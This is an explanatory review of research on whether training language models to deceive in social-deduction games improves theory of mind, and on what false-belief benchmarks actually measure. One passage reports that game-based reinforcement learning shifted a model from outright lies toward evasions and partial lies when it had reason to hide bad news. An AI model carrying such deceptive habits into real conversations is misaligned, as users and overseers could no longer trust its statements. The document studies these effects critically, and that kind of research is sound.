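# Whether deception training improves theory of mind in language models

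## The claim that practising deception teaches a model to track beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it when they guess what a colleague already knows, or see why a friend is looking for keys in the wrong room. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces much of the research to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Psychologists later asked the same question about children, and computer scientists now ask it about language models. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports mixed results for these models.

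One proposal for strengthening theory of mind in language models is to have them practise deception. The reasoning is that a player who bluffs, lies or hides a role has to think about what the others believe, so a model that learns to do these things well should get better at tracking beliefs in general. This is plausible, but a player can also win by deception without tracking anyone's beliefs, which makes the claim hard to test.

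### False beliefs and orders of belief

A false-belief test is a question that one can answer only by tracking what someone wrongly believes. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, but anyone who answers from the facts will say the box. To answer correctly, one must keep Sally's outdated belief separate from one's own knowledge, which children can do by about age four (Leslie, 1994).

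"Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a first-order belief attribution. The order is the depth of nesting, so "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order. Suppose the story is changed so that Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble to the box, and Anne does not notice her. Sally now knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is still in the basket. The correct answer to "Where does Anne expect Sally to look?" is therefore the basket, although Sally will look in the box.

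### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers then adapt it with further training, and the experiments on deception mostly use two methods for this.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give higher probability to examples of correct answers. They had stronger models play games such as Werewolf, kept the winning players' turns from 292 games, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate those turns.

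Reinforcement learning supplies no examples to copy. The model tries a response, a rule or a judge scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In their next stage He and colleagues had the model play each starting position eight times and scored each game by whether the model's side won. A score of this kind, which depends only on winning or losing the whole game, is an outcome reward. What drives the learning is how a game compares with the other attempts at the same position:

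$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the eight games}}{\text{standard deviation of the eight rewards}}$$

If the model wins two of the eight games, each win gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training then reinforces all the model's turns in a winning game equally, whether they were shrewd accusations or pointless remarks. A belief reward avoids this problem because the model earns it by correctly stating a hidden fact about other players, such as who the werewolf is, whichever side wins.

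### Four kinds of practice

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, say an agent deceives when, for its own ends, it intentionally causes a target to form or keep a belief that the agent thinks is false. Deception training rewards a model for causing another player to believe something false. The term can suggest at least four activities, which make different demands on the model.

The plainest form of deception to practise is lying in conversation, where the model talks to a partner and earns reward if the partner accepts something untrue. Bluffing with bets doesn't require a false statement. For example, a poker player raises with a weak hand, and the opponent takes the raise as a sign of strength and folds.

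A model can also practise deception by playing the hidden side of a hidden-role game, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing team. In the version of Werewolf that He and colleagues use, two werewolves play against four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, and each day everyone speaks once and votes to execute a suspect. The werewolves win when there are at least as many of them as villagers, so they have to pass for villagers through several rounds of talking and voting.

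A model can also play the villager. The villager has to see through lies and gets no reward for planting false beliefs, so this is not deception training, even though the game involves deception. Saad and colleagues train only this side. Their model plays a good-side investigator in a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which players send small teams on missions and a secret evil minority can sabotage any mission it joins. Other experiments mix the roles. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rotate the trained player across both sides in their main comparison of games, so any gain could come from lying, from detecting lies, or from neither.

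Developers must weigh any improvement in belief tracking against the deceptive habits a model picks up from the training, which it may acquire even if its belief tracking doesn't improve. These habits can carry over to other settings. On AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on their games cut outright lies from 47% to 31% of dialogues but raised partial lies, such as evasions, from 27% to 45%, with no significant change in truthful replies.

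### The argument for the claim

The claim starts from the idea that a deceiver makes another person's false belief a sub-goal of a larger plan. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this idea from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, the psychologists who introduced the false-belief task in 1983. In the game Werewolf, for example, the werewolf can survive the vote only if the villagers think it is innocent, so it looks for words that will convince them. A planner that did not understand that others can be wrong could not form such a plan. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) applies this point in its experimental design, in which an agent that acts on its own preferences without modelling its partner cannot deceive. Alon, Barnby and colleagues add that a manipulator must not only create false beliefs but also avoid revealing its own intentions.

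The next step in the argument is training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the reward. If representing other players' beliefs leads to more successful lies, then rewarding successful lies should favour models that represent beliefs, even if the training includes no questions about Sally and her marble. The last step is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those used in training. A mechanism for working out what the villagers believe about the werewolf should also work for what Sally believes about a marble.

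Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, put the first part of this reasoning into a formula. Their players are game-playing neural networks that move soldiers around a map, not language models. A red soldier tries to find and kill a general, blue soldiers try to rescue him, and blue cannot see who is red. For each action $a$ the red soldier estimates the factor by which a watching blue soldier would revise its belief that red is red:

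$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that a soldier on team $z$ would take the action, given what the observer thinks the soldier can see, and $P(z)$ is the observer's current belief that the soldier is on team $z$. All of these are red's guesses about what blue is thinking. Red then gets a bonus proportional to $-\log\rho$, which is positive when the action makes it look less red.

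As an invented example, say the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier is red, and expects a red soldier to fire east half the time and any other soldier 5% of the time. Then $\rho = 0.5/(0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05)$, or about 3.6, and firing east carries a penalty of about 1.3 before scaling. If the general stands to the east and the observer does not know it, the shot looks equally likely from any team, so $\rho$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. Whether the same shot is revealing or harmless depends on what red believes that blue believes, which is second-order reasoning.

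Red players with this bonus deceived the others more effectively and also performed better. This is decent evidence that estimates of other players' beliefs are useful to a deceiver. It is not evidence that rewarding deception produces such estimates, because Aitchison and colleagues built in the module that makes them, trained it on the other players' own predictions, and removed it after training.

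Detecting deception may also require at least as much belief tracking as deceiving does. Saad and colleagues hold that a deceiver reasons one order above its target, so an investigator must model how the deceiver is modelling the investigator. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) reports something similar from simulated societies, where investigators needed to be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them, although those agents were given their levels of theory of mind and did not learn them from practice. If this reasoning is sound, playing the villager should teach a model to track beliefs at least as well as playing the werewolf, which weakens the case for training on deception in particular.

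### How far researchers have taken it

*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this claim. It trains models on the game Who's the Spy and names theory of mind as one of the abilities the game targets. Three players share a secret word, a fourth has a related one, and everyone describes their word before a vote. To measure social reasoning outside the game, the paper uses SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense about social situations, rather than a false-belief test. The game is also not a pure case of deception, because players aren't told who has the odd word and the spy can start hiding only after guessing that it is the spy.

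He and colleagues conclude that winning and losing games can teach "transferable social reasoning". They test this on games the model had not trained on, against a new opponent, and in the AI-LieDar conversations, but they do not measure false-belief understanding. Zhang and colleagues find outcome rewards unreliable and report clearer gains when the reward is for inferring roles correctly. Saad and colleagues include beliefs in the training material most explicitly, using 1,000 written reasoning traces that state what each player believes and, for strong suspects, what that player wants others to believe. They test the trained model only on Avalon games.

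Other researchers present these games as tests of theory of mind and make no claim about training. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) treats them as a good test because players must reason about others' intentions and beliefs to succeed. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) describes repeated games of Avalon as a much more demanding test of social cognition than short written stories. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 submitted agents, which included a Mafia game to examine sustained deception. The organisers warn that the Mafia rankings partly reflect which agents survived their opponents' errors. This matters for training too, because an outcome reward depends only on winning and could therefore reward a model for its opponents' errors.

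### Where the argument breaks

In the game Werewolf, a model playing a werewolf could learn to always say "I am a villager". Early in training it may sometimes confess, and it will tend to lose those games, so reinforcement learning soon teaches it to deny. This fully counts as deception training, because the denial causes false beliefs and earns reward. Yet the model would say the same sentence whatever the villagers thought, even if they all knew the truth.

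In the six-player game above, werewolves who rely on the flat denial would win about 87% of the time if the villagers had no special powers and each day's vote removed a random player. After the first night, two werewolves face three villagers. The vote removes a villager with probability 3/5, which leaves two against two, and the werewolves win. Otherwise it removes a werewolf, and the remaining one kills again that night. It then faces two villagers and survives the next vote, and so wins, with probability 2/3. The total is 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15. Against voters this poor, a theory of mind could add very little to the werewolves' win rate.

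A rule like "always deny" is a shortcut that gives the right answer without any reasoning about minds. Trained models do find such shortcuts. At one stage, the hidden players in He and colleagues' study began copying their opponents' speeches, and the hidden side's extra wins did not carry over to an unfamiliar opponent. Training can also reward poor play. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) points out that one team always wins a game of Werewolf, however badly everyone plays.

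Defenders of the claim can fairly answer that good opponents learn to exploit fixed rules. If the villagers learn that werewolves always deny, or always copy, the werewolf must do something that depends on what the villagers currently suspect. The claim is therefore more plausible for training against strong and varied opponents than against one fixed model. Even then, the reward is for winning, so the model will learn to track beliefs only if it can find that strategy and nothing simpler works as well.

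Deception training may also only prompt a model to use an ability it already has. Ellawela had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon without any training and varied how long they reasoned before acting. With more reasoning, evil players held back from sabotage on early missions to build trust in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 comparison games at the low setting. The samples are small, but the more patient deception appeared without the model having learned anything new about minds. *Readable Minds* (2026) found a similar change in poker among agents that differed in memory rather than in deception practice. Agents that remembered earlier hands modelled their opponents and used those models to deceive them, while agents without memory did neither. He and colleagues describe an open debate about whether reinforcement learning on outcomes, in general, adds abilities or only makes existing ones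 more likely to surface.

Finding that good deceivers have good theory of mind also does little to support the claim, because the theory of mind may have come first and led to the deception. This happened in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, where agents started with a recursive theory of mind and came to distort their messages as they pursued reward.

### What a fair test needs

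A test of the claim needs a comparison group trained without deception, a measure outside the training task, and a check that better general reasoning did not cause the gain. The results of Lyu and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. These are SocialIQA scores, in per cent, for two sizes of the same model family (1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network):

| Training | Smaller model (1.5B) | Larger model (7B) |
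|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.6 | 75.4 |
| Who's the Spy | 60.7 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| Noughts and crosses | 64.1 | 76.4 |

Training on Who's the Spy more than doubled the smaller model's SocialIQA score, but training on mathematics or on noughts and crosses raised it more, so the gain is weak evidence that hidden roles helped. SocialIQA offers three answers per question, so blind guessing scores about 33. The smaller model started below that, probably because it was failing to answer in the required form, which almost any further training might fix. The larger model did not have this problem, and its score barely changed after training on the game.

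Mathematics is a useful but loose comparison, because it differs from a hidden-role game in nearly every way. A tighter comparison would keep the players, the talk and the amount of training the same and remove only the reward for misleading. One group could play werewolves and another villagers, or the second group could do a perspective-taking task, in which the model works out what another person sees, knows or believes and no one tries to mislead anyone. If both groups improve equally, the improvement did not come from the deception.

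Any test of belief tracking outside the game must differ enough from it that habits learned in the game don't help. Another hidden-role game is a weak choice because denial and copying may work there too. A false-belief test differs more, though models can sometimes pass one by using cues in its wording.

To check for gains in general reasoning, the researcher needs questions that are equally hard to follow but don't involve beliefs. For example, if someone photographs the marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, where is the marble in the photograph? Like the question about Sally, this requires keeping an outdated record separate from the facts, but a photograph has no beliefs. A model that improves equally on both kinds of question has probably become better at following stories. An improvement only on the Sally questions, and only in the group that practised deceiving, would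 support the claim.

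## What false-belief tests show about a language model

Researchers have given false-belief tests to language models for several years and still disagree about what a good score means. They disagree about facts, such as whether a small change to a story makes a model answer incorrectly, and about what the tests measure.

### From Kosinski's stories to Clever Hans

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models two kinds of false-belief story. In one kind, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as with Sally's marble. In the other, a container has a misleading label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) reprint one of these in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see what is inside, reads the label. The right answer is that Sam expects chocolate.

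GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it.

In 2023 Tomer Ullman, one of the three psychologists above, responded with small changes to the story that reverse the right answer. In one version, the bag is made of transparent plastic. It still holds popcorn and no chocolate, the label still says "chocolate", and Sam still reads the label on a bag she has never seen before. But she can now see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn. Models that had solved the original story, including GPT-3.5, still answered "chocolate". They had apparently responded to the mismatch between label and contents without considering what Sam could see.

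Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of stress tests in 2024. The models they tested also failed on altered stories, and the researchers attributed the earlier successes to shallow rules of thumb. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioners. In one of their stories, a hard drive labelled "video files" contains only audio. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label because the drive holds audio, so she should still believe it holds audio after she reads the label.

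These failures are also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that the hard-drive story introduces the label with the word "confusingly", which leads readers to expect that somebody will be confused. They also cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, although the models did much worse still. And a model could fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't connect transparency with being able to see inside, which would be a gap in its knowledge of materials more than of minds.

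### How reasoning models do

Most newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen this reasoning. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four such models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four passed the first-order Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the second-order ones. Ullman's published alterations could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote eight new stories on the same principles. They report scores for seven, with two questions each.

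The models had little trouble with five of the seven. On these, Claude scored ten out of ten with reasoning switched on and seven with it switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes a label himself and then reads the words "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach. This is a good reply to Ullman, because a model that fails when the wording is odd may have the ability but use it inconsistently.

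No model solved the other two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns and enters the room, the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and described the story in its reasoning summary as a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues suspect that solving it requires picturing the room. It seems at least as likely that the model recognised a familiar plot and gave the usual answer. The story is also a little unfair, since it adds that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which suggests that he will look on the chest.

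The same paper reproduces benchmark scores from Kim and colleagues (2025) that support the second explanation. On a reworded version of ToMi, a set of Sally–Anne stories, the reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right, against 38.5% for GPT-4o, which does not reason first. On the true-belief questions, in which the character watches the move and so knows where the object is, o1-preview got 36% and GPT-4o 80.5%. A model that always named the original place would score 100% on the false-belief questions and 0% on the true-belief ones, so part of o1-preview's perfect score may come from a preference for that answer. More reasoning raised the full o1 model's true-belief score from 37% to 49% but cut o3-mini's from 65.5% to 28.5%. These figures may not hold for the stronger models released since.

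### How the main datasets are built

ToMi (2019) consists of short stories that a program assembles from templates, with questions about where an object is, where it was at the beginning and where the characters think it is. Hi-ToM extends this format to more characters and to fourth-order questions, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the beans are.

*FANToM* (2023) uses conversations instead of stories. A character leaves the conversation, misses some information and returns, and the model has to work out who knows what. Under the strictest scoring, the model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related set correctly. GPT-4o scored 11% and o1-preview 44% on this measure, in results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce.

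OpenToM has longer stories whose characters have likes and dislikes, so its questions can cover attitudes as well as locations. In one story, Matthew loves bananas, someone moves the bananas away from him, and the question is how he feels about it. ExploreToM uses a program to generate many possible plots and search for those that a chosen language model gets wrong. *ToMBench* (2024) covers the widest range, with multiple-choice questions on eight kinds of task from psychology. Its questions were written from scratch, in English and Chinese, so that they would not already be in models' training data.

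### Scoring well without tracking beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They first suspected shortcuts when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on easier ones.

Their audit starts with a small, varied sample of questions and correct answers from a dataset. They show the sample to a language model and ask it to propose rules that might predict the answers, such as "choose the last container mentioned". They turn each rule into a few lines of code and run it on questions that were not in the sample. They then compare the rule's accuracy $A(h)$ with a baseline:

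$$A(h) - A_0 \ge 0.2, \qquad A_0 = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{K},\ A_{\text{majority}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answer options, and $A_{\text{majority}}$ is the score from always giving the most common answer. With four equally common options, the baseline is 25%, so a rule counts as a shortcut if it scores at least 45% and the difference from the baseline is statistically significant.

A second check tests whether features of the answer options, such as their length or how many words they share with the story, give away the correct answer. For each feature $Z$, it measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether an option is correct, $Y$. This is the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ divided by the entropy of $Y$, which is 0 for a useless feature and 1 for one that reveals the answer. Zhong and colleagues flag a dataset if it fails the first check or if its average over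 features is at least 0.15.

Four of the eight datasets failed: ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. OpenToM passed, as did ToMATO, which is based on conversations, and two datasets that include video. The audit did not cover ToMBench. These are the main rules it found:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left | 95% overall, 99% on third and fourth order |
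| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent one; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | For "Does X know ...?", answer yes if X's name appears in a short extract; for questions of fact, reject the option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions covered |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |

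Some of these rules are more damaging than others. "Where is the apple really?" is a question about a fact, and the last container is the right answer. The ToMi rule therefore mostly shows that an overall ToMi score mixes questions about beliefs with questions about facts. One of the two FANToM rules also concerns facts. The Hi-ToM rule is more serious because it works best on the questions that should require the most belief tracking.

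In an invented example, Ruth, Omar and Lena are in a kitchen, and a key is in the drawer. Ruth leaves. Omar moves the key to a jar and leaves. Lena then moves it to a tin and leaves. Each person sees everything that happens until they leave, including who else is there.

Where does Ruth think Omar thinks Lena thinks the key is? Ruth is the outermost person, and the key was in the drawer when she left, so the rule gives "drawer". Belief tracking takes longer but gives the same answer. Lena knows that the key is in the tin. Omar missed the move to the tin, so he thinks Lena thinks the key is in the jar, where she watched him put it. Ruth missed both moves, so she thinks the key is still in the drawer and has no reason to suppose that Omar thinks otherwise, or that he thinks Lena does.

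When the names are reversed, the question becomes "Where does Lena think Omar thinks Ruth thinks the key is?" and the rule gives the wrong answer. It gives "tin" because the key was in the tin when Lena left, but the right answer is the drawer. Ruth left while the key was in the drawer and still believes it is there. Omar knows this because he moved the key after she had gone, and Lena watched all of it.

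A rule can score 99% only if questions like the second one are rare. Including more of them would fix this fault, though a language model might use another rule. Zhong and colleagues found questions about intentions and attitudes harder to solve with such rules than questions about where someone thinks an object is. They also acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts.

### What the word "thinks" does

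Even a balanced test can mislead if the researcher looks only at the false-belief half. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 short stories, made from 12 basic stories in 16 versions each. The character either misses the object being moved or watches it happen, and the text ends with either "John thinks the wine is in the ..." or "John goes to get the wine from the ...". The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't do well by always choosing the first or last place mentioned.

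Across the models, "thinks" improved answers when the character had missed the move and worsened them when the character had seen it. The wording with "goes to get" had the opposite effect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of the OLMo 2 model at the end of its basic training on text. The researchers searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the stories.

| Model size | Wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Sensitivity |
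|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | goes to get | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 7B | thinks | 56 | 69 | 25 |
| 13B | goes to get | 54 | 90 | 44 |
| 13B | thinks | 94 | 19 | 13 |
| 32B | goes to get | 83 | 75 | 58 |
| 32B | thinks | 98 | 35 | 33 |

The last column is the sum of the other two scores minus 100. Since there are only two places to choose from, this is how much more often the model names the old place when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. A model that ignores what the character saw gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

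With "thinks", the 13B model scored 94% on false beliefs. But it also named the old place in 81% of the stories in which the character had watched the move, so the character's knowledge made only a small difference to its answer. The lower score of 54% came with a much higher sensitivity to what the character knew.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the word "thinks". A speaker who agrees with Alex tends to say "Alex knows", so "Alex thinks" suggests that Alex may be wrong. To test this, they took the difference between a model's internal activity on the two wordings and added it while the model read a "goes to get" story. This made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as using "thinks" does. They do not conclude that the models lack theory of mind, and they note that the wording affects people similarly.

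Training models to follow instructions weakened the effect, while training them to reason strengthened it. This may not conflict with de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes answers more robust, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two place names directly, which gave their reasoning models no chance to reason before answering. Training a model to reason may make its immediate answer more stereotyped while also giving it a way to correct that answer.

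### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's results concern the answers, and Ullman's alterations are an attempt to examine the computation, so both can be right.

They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching its own forehead counts as evidence of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to pass by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. Nobody would conclude from this that the robot recognises itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

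The claim about deception training depends on how a model gets its answers, even if a company that wants a helpful assistant may only need them to be right. Practice at bluffing villagers in a game should help the model predict where Sally will look for her marble only if it does something similar in both cases. If it learned one set of tricks for the game and already had another for the test, there would be no reason to expect the training to transfer.

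It can be hard to tell when a model passes a false-belief test without reasoning about beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Companies may also train their models on published stories that earlier versions got wrong. Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a program a multiplication table and adding the problems it got wrong, so that it answers more of them correctly without learning to multiply. They recommend using open models that do not change between tests.

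### Predicting, acting and persuading

Most false-belief tests ask a model to predict what a character will do but never require it to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that this makes the tests a poor guide to how a model deals with others. People who can predict what a friend will do normally use that knowledge when deciding how to respond, but language models often don't. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem as the "knowing-doing gap".

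Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for predicting another agent's behaviour and "functional theory of mind" for adapting to it. They measure how well a model adapts by its regret, which is the reward it gives up per round compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward the best reply would have earned. In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has a regret of about 1.

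The largest Llama 2 model predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

Game theory recommends mixing the three moves evenly because no opponent can exploit it. That is sensible against an unknown opponent, but not against one that has just played rock fifty times in a row. However, the finding depends on the model. A smaller model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output had a regret of only 0.07, even though it predicted the opponent's move just 64% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to the model's moves.

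Deception training rewards a model for how it acts, so a false-belief test could miss a real gain from it. For example, a model trained to play Werewolf might learn to exploit what the villagers believe without getting better at answering questions about what Sally believes in a test story.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, also object to tests in which the model only observes. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals by revealing facts about them. The target is a simple program that starts with some of the facts and always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences. Suppose its preferences are for AI safety and fast AI development, it currently favours proposal C, and the persuader's goal is to get it to choose A. The target switches to A if the persuader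 reveals that A speeds up development and that C harms safety, but it chooses B if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader must therefore select facts to suit this particular target.

In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other it has to ask. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and for people:

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values shown | Hidden |
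|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

When o3 had to ask questions, it did no better than the researchers' 10% chance level. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). The same group had found a similar pattern with the older model o1 in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025).

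Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 can match facts to preferences but does not plan how to find out what someone thinks and then change it. They concede that weak planning, limited memory or a poor fit with such an uncooperative partner could also explain the result. The poor fit probably played some part. When people took the target's role and followed assigned preferences, o3 succeeded in 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders in 34%, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers discarded more than half of the games, mostly because targets had not followed their assigned preferences even before the conversation began.

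Human targets may have volunteered more about themselves, or o3 may have persuaded them with rhetoric that would have worked on anyone. If it was rhetoric, o3 didn't need to track what its targets believed, much like the werewolf who says "I am a villager" whatever the others think. Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks their beliefs. A high false-belief score is also weak evidence that a model can change people's minds.

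### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for belief tracking in the model's internal activity, which bears more directly on Hu and colleagues' question about computation. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. Neither character can see what the other does unless the story says so.

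"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" examines how Llama-3-70B handles short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. It found that as the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance, and stores the marks for a character and a container together with the mark for the drink. When asked what a character believes a container holds, the model uses the character and container to find the drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the drink's name from the story. If the story says that one character can watch the other, the model creates another mark linking the two and uses it to add what the observer saw.

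The evidence comes from copying the model's internal activity from one story into another. In the first story, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee. In the second, Carla goes first and pours tea. Both prompts ask about Carla's drink, so the correct answer is "coffee" (the second drink) for the first story and "tea" (the first drink) for the second. The researchers copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the model while it was processing the first. When they copied it from late layers, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When they copied it from middle layers, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense only if the middle layers hold an instruction to retrieve the first drink, which the model then applied to the first story.

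This is strong evidence that the model isn't just reacting to the wording of the question. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models and in stories from another dataset. But the finding has two limits as evidence of theory of mind. The researchers analysed only stories for which the model had answered correctly, so the mechanism may not explain harder cases. Also, looking up which drink goes with which character would answer "What did Carla pour?", which isn't a question about beliefs. The step that adds what an observer saw is closer to theory of mind, because it makes the answer depend on who could see what.

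### What a test needs before a gain on it counts

A gain in theory of mind should make a model more sensitive to what a character knows, so the test needs true-belief stories to match its false-belief ones. Suppose a model must choose between an object's old and new places, and after training on Werewolf its false-belief score rises from 60% to 90% while its true-belief score falls from 80% to 50%. The model now picks the old place 30 percentage points more often in both kinds of story. The gap between the two is still 40 points, so the model is no more sensitive to what the character knows, although the false-belief score alone would suggest a large improvement.

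The test should also have many questions on which the known shortcuts fail, like the one about what Lena thinks Omar thinks Ruth thinks. A researcher can run the shortcuts on the test before and after training and check whether a shortcut would also have produced the model's new right answers. New stories in several wordings help with this, and the model should get credit for a story only when it answers every version correctly. If people also do badly on a story, it may be poorly written.

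Control questions like the one about the photograph of the marble are still necessary. Because deception training rewards action, the tests should also include a task in which the model must find out what someone believes and use what it learns. Moore and colleagues' game is a useful template, because its target ignores rhetoric and the researcher can compare how the model does when the target's beliefs are hidden and when they are visible. If training improves only the visible version, the model has become better at using information it is given about a mind. An improvement in the hidden version, with a new partner and no lying involved, would be much harder to explain without better theory of mind. Asking players during a game whom they suspect measures belief more directly, but only within the game they trained on.

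## Children taught to deceive

The most direct support for the claim comes from a 2018 experiment with three-year-olds. The psychologists Xiao Pan Ding, Gail Heyman, Kang Lee and four colleagues taught the children to win a game by misleading an adult, then tested their theory of mind.

### Four days of hiding treats

Ding's team worked with 42 children in China, averaging just over 40 months old, who showed no ability to deceive at the start. Children of this age usually fail false-belief tests but pass them within a year or so. On four consecutive days, each child hid a treat, such as popcorn, in one hand, and an adult had to choose whichever hand the child indicated. If the adult chose the empty hand, the child kept the treat. The researchers randomly assigned the children to two groups and taught only one group to mislead the adult.

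According to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, the taught children improved significantly in theory of mind and in executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and impulses, while the control children did not. The taught children also outperformed the controls on the tests, according to the University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits*. This direct comparison matters because one group's gain can reach statistical significance and the other's narrowly miss it even when the two gains hardly differ.

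Both groups aged four days, got to know the adult and played the same game, so none of these can explain a difference between them. But with just 21 children in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would put the average taught child ahead of roughly four-fifths of the controls. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size.

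A child can also win every round of the game by pointing to the empty hand, without considering what the adult believes, because the adult always chooses the hand the child indicates. The werewolf who always says "I am a villager" wins in much the same way. Four days of pointing to the empty place might even help a child pass the test without thinking about Sally, since her marble is in the box and the right answer is the empty basket. The habit would not help with a mislabelled container or a question about what someone wants. A matching story in which Sally watches the move would reveal the habit, because the right answer would then be the box.

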